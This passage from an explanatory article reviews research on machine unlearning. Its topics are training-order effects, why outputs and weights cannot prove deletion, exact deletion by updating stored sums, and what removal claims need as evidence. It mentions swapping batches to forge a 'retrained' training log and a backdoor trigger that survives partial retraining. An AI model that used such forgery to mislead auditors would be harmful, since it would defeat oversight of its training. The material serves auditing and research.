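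Language models also memorise far more than a threshold does, so their weights might already contain the information needed for deletion. It is an open question whether a procedure could extract that information and use it for certified unlearning. The theorems are therefore a good reason to reject a blanket guarantee for forget-only methods, but they don't explain why a particular attempt on a language model failed. They also don't cover methods that train on a retain set, as many of the better-performing ones do.

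### The order of training

A second obstacle is that developers train chatbots in stages, with different data in each. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025; presented at COLM 2026) calls an unlearning method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set. The paper shows that the result of a local method depends on the order of the earlier training stages, which the method does not use.

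The proof concerns linear regression, and a model with one weight w shows the main step. If the example to be forgotten has the loss (w − y)², one step of gradient ascent changes w to w + 2η(w − y), where η is the step size. For two models that learned the same data in different orders, y cancels when we subtract one weight from the other, so the difference grows by a factor of 1 + 2η at every step. With η at 0.05, an initial difference of 0.1 grows to 11.7 after 50 steps, so the two models can't both be close to the same model retrained without the example.

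The theorem has a gap, because retraining in two different orders may produce two different references. A developer could then require each model to match only its own reference. The experiments avoid this problem. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on instructions, then on TOFU's invented authors, then on school mathematics. They inserted a stage of safety refusals at one of four positions and later tried to make the model unlearn the refusals. Without that stage, the training sequence is the same in all four cases, so there is only one reference to match.

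The table shows how far the average log probability of the refusals fell after one pass of NPO. Larger numbers mean more forgetting.

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.93 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| Second | 0.66 | 2.21 | 4.00 |
| Third | 1.22 | 3.45 | 3.07 |
| Last | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Forgetting was nearly always slowest when the model had just learned the refusals. Side effects also varied: in two larger models, the change in mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Yu and colleagues did not measure which order came closest to the retrained reference, but models that differ this much cannot all match it.

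Training order also affected whether unlearning one phrasing suppressed another. In a smaller experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned two phrasings of the same unsafe answers and then unlearned one of them. The other phrasing also became much less likely in only two of the six training orders.

Yu and colleagues conclude that no removal method that is local and ignores the training history can guarantee equivalence to retraining. This conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it does not cover methods that use retained data, models built for later removal, or certified procedures with more access to the model or data. The experiments also removed a whole stage of fine-tuning, which is quite different from removing one passage from pretraining.

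### Why weights and outputs are weak proof

Even if a developer did retrain a model, an outsider could not confirm this from the finished weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) points out that different data can lead to the same weights. Training usually averages the gradients of a small batch of examples before each step. A batch with gradients of 2 and 4 has the same average as one with gradients of 1 and 5, so both move the weight equally. A dishonest developer could replace every batch in the training log that contains the deleted record with one that doesn't but has nearly the same average, and present the old model as a retrained one.

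Thudi and colleagues found such replacements for standard models and datasets, within a small error per step. They conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a property of the procedure, and that an auditor has to check that the developer ran it. Their result is a strong objection to treating one set of weights, or an unaudited log, as proof. It goes a little too far as a criticism of the definition, because exact unlearning compares the probabilities of models under honest training, which excludes carefully chosen batches.

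*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes definitions based on retraining as generally impossible to audit, and proposes a statistical criterion that someone can check on a model's outputs. But Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that no score calculated from outputs alone can show that information has left a network's hidden layers.

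Let f be the original model and g any model that passes the output tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put the last hidden layers of both, h_f and h_g, side by side in a new model and connect h_f to the output with weights of zero:

output = V_g h_g(x) + 0 × h_f(x) + b_g = g(x),

where V_g and b_g are the weights and constants of g's final layer. The new model gives exactly the same outputs as g for every input, yet a probe can read everything from its hidden layer that it could read from the original's. The proof assumes that the developer is free to add such unused parts. If an auditor knows the exact features and the model is a simple linear one on top of them, enough outputs do determine its weights.

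This model would have to be built deliberately, but a much simpler change has the same effect. Deleting an image classifier's output for the digit 3 reduces its accuracy on that digit to zero and leaves every hidden layer unchanged. People who can only send prompts to a model gain nothing from hidden features that never affect its answers, but people who can download the weights may be able to reconnect those features to the output.

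Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend comparing each hidden layer with those of several models retrained without the removed data. Probes should be as accurate on the original model after removal as on the retrained models. That accuracy can be above chance, since a model trained without any 3s can still tell them apart from other digits. In their test of 14 methods, no method without a guarantee matched the retrained models on every probe. Even a match would be evidence only about the probes they had chosen.

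### A network with exact deletion

The same paper gives a method for exact deletion, for what it calls written networks. The developer designs the features φ before seeing any data, and only the final layer depends on the training examples. Ridge regression gives its weights as

W = (G + λI)⁻¹B, where G = Σ φφᵀ and B = Σ φyᵀ.

Here y is an example's label and λ is the penalty. W depends on the data only through the sums G and B, so the developer can delete an example by subtracting its terms from both and solving again. If three examples have a single feature φ with values 1, 2 and 3, and their labels are 2, 3 and 7, then G is 14, B is 29 and, with λ at 1, W is 29/15, or 1.93. Deleting the last example leaves G at 5 and B at 8, so W becomes 8/6, or 1.33, exactly what training on only the first two would give.

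This is consistent with Radić and colleagues' results, because the developer has stored G and B as well as W. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for d features, any method that can exactly answer every possible single deletion must store on the order of d² numbers.

Subtracting deleted data from sums is an old technique. The new part covers two later steps where a deletion could change a choice, which are selecting λ and having the model label more images for its own training. The method calculates how far a deletion can move each score and rechecks only the choices that were close enough to change. Apart from rounding errors, it matched full retraining in all 2,400 deletion requests on three sets of images.

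The networks are weak, though, with only 49 per cent accuracy on a standard set of small photographs when all the features were designed by hand. Features from a large pretrained network raised this to 98 per cent, but the guarantee then covers only the examples used to fit the final layer, not the pretraining images. The experiments included no language models. The same technique could be applied to a language model whose training text influenced only a final linear layer, but ordinary pretraining changes every layer.

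Exact deletion also doesn't hide who asked for it. Someone who had the models from before and after the deletion could pick out the deleted examples with a score of 0.89 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. With only the later model, they did no better than chance.

### What a developer can claim

A developer who says that a model has forgotten something might mean that no tested prompt elicits it, that no tested retraining restores it, or that the model matches one that was never trained on it. These claims need different evidence.

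When removal is tested with prompts, the evidence is a record of the questions, decoding settings and number of attempts. If 3,000 sampled answers contain no leak, the true leak rate is probably below about one in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure applies only to prompts chosen in the same way, so it is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker with a new approach would succeed. Xu and colleagues also want developers to set the pass mark before they test and to repeat the tests after later updates.

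A developer who claims that removal withstands retraining needs a control like Deeb and Roger's, a model that never had the content and goes through the same further training. No result can show that retraining will never restore a fact, because enough training can teach any model a fact. The developer can claim only that the model relearned the content no faster than the control learned it, for the amounts and kinds of training data tried.

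To claim that a model matches one that never saw the content, a developer needs proof that the removal procedure achieves this and evidence of having followed it. Retraining without the content provides the proof by definition, as does retraining only the affected part of a system built from separately trained shards. For the evidence, Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which a program produces evidence that it ran as stated. Prompting and relearning tests can support or refute the claim but cannot prove it.

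This claim also depends on a complete forget set. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained image classifiers with a backdoor, a visual trigger that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. When they retrained without the 10 per cent of poisoned images that a defender was assumed to know about, the trigger still worked 76 to 100 per cent of the time. A model that perfectly matched this retrained reference would have kept the backdoor.

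### When there is no forget set

For many facts and skills, including addition, nobody can list the training examples to leave out when retraining a model. Slides from Yonsei University describe a model that learns general mathematics from a set of examples. Suppressing its answers leaves the skill in place, while retraining without the examples removes it. That comparison works because someone knows which examples taught the skill. With web text, each way of choosing which examples to leave out would produce a different retrained model.

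Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but with people's own photographs in which the character appeared. The model can still generate images of Mickey Mouse, even though it matches a reference model that never saw the copyrighted pictures. Leaving out the photographs as well would define a different reference, and a request to "remove Mickey Mouse" could mean either one.

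In such cases, the claim that a model matches one that never saw the content has no definite meaning until someone chooses a forget set. Deeb and Roger's definition depends instead on whether a different fact would have left different weights. This avoids the problem for some single facts, but an equivalent for skills is hard to define. A developer can still report which prompts and retraining failed to bring back the fact or skill.
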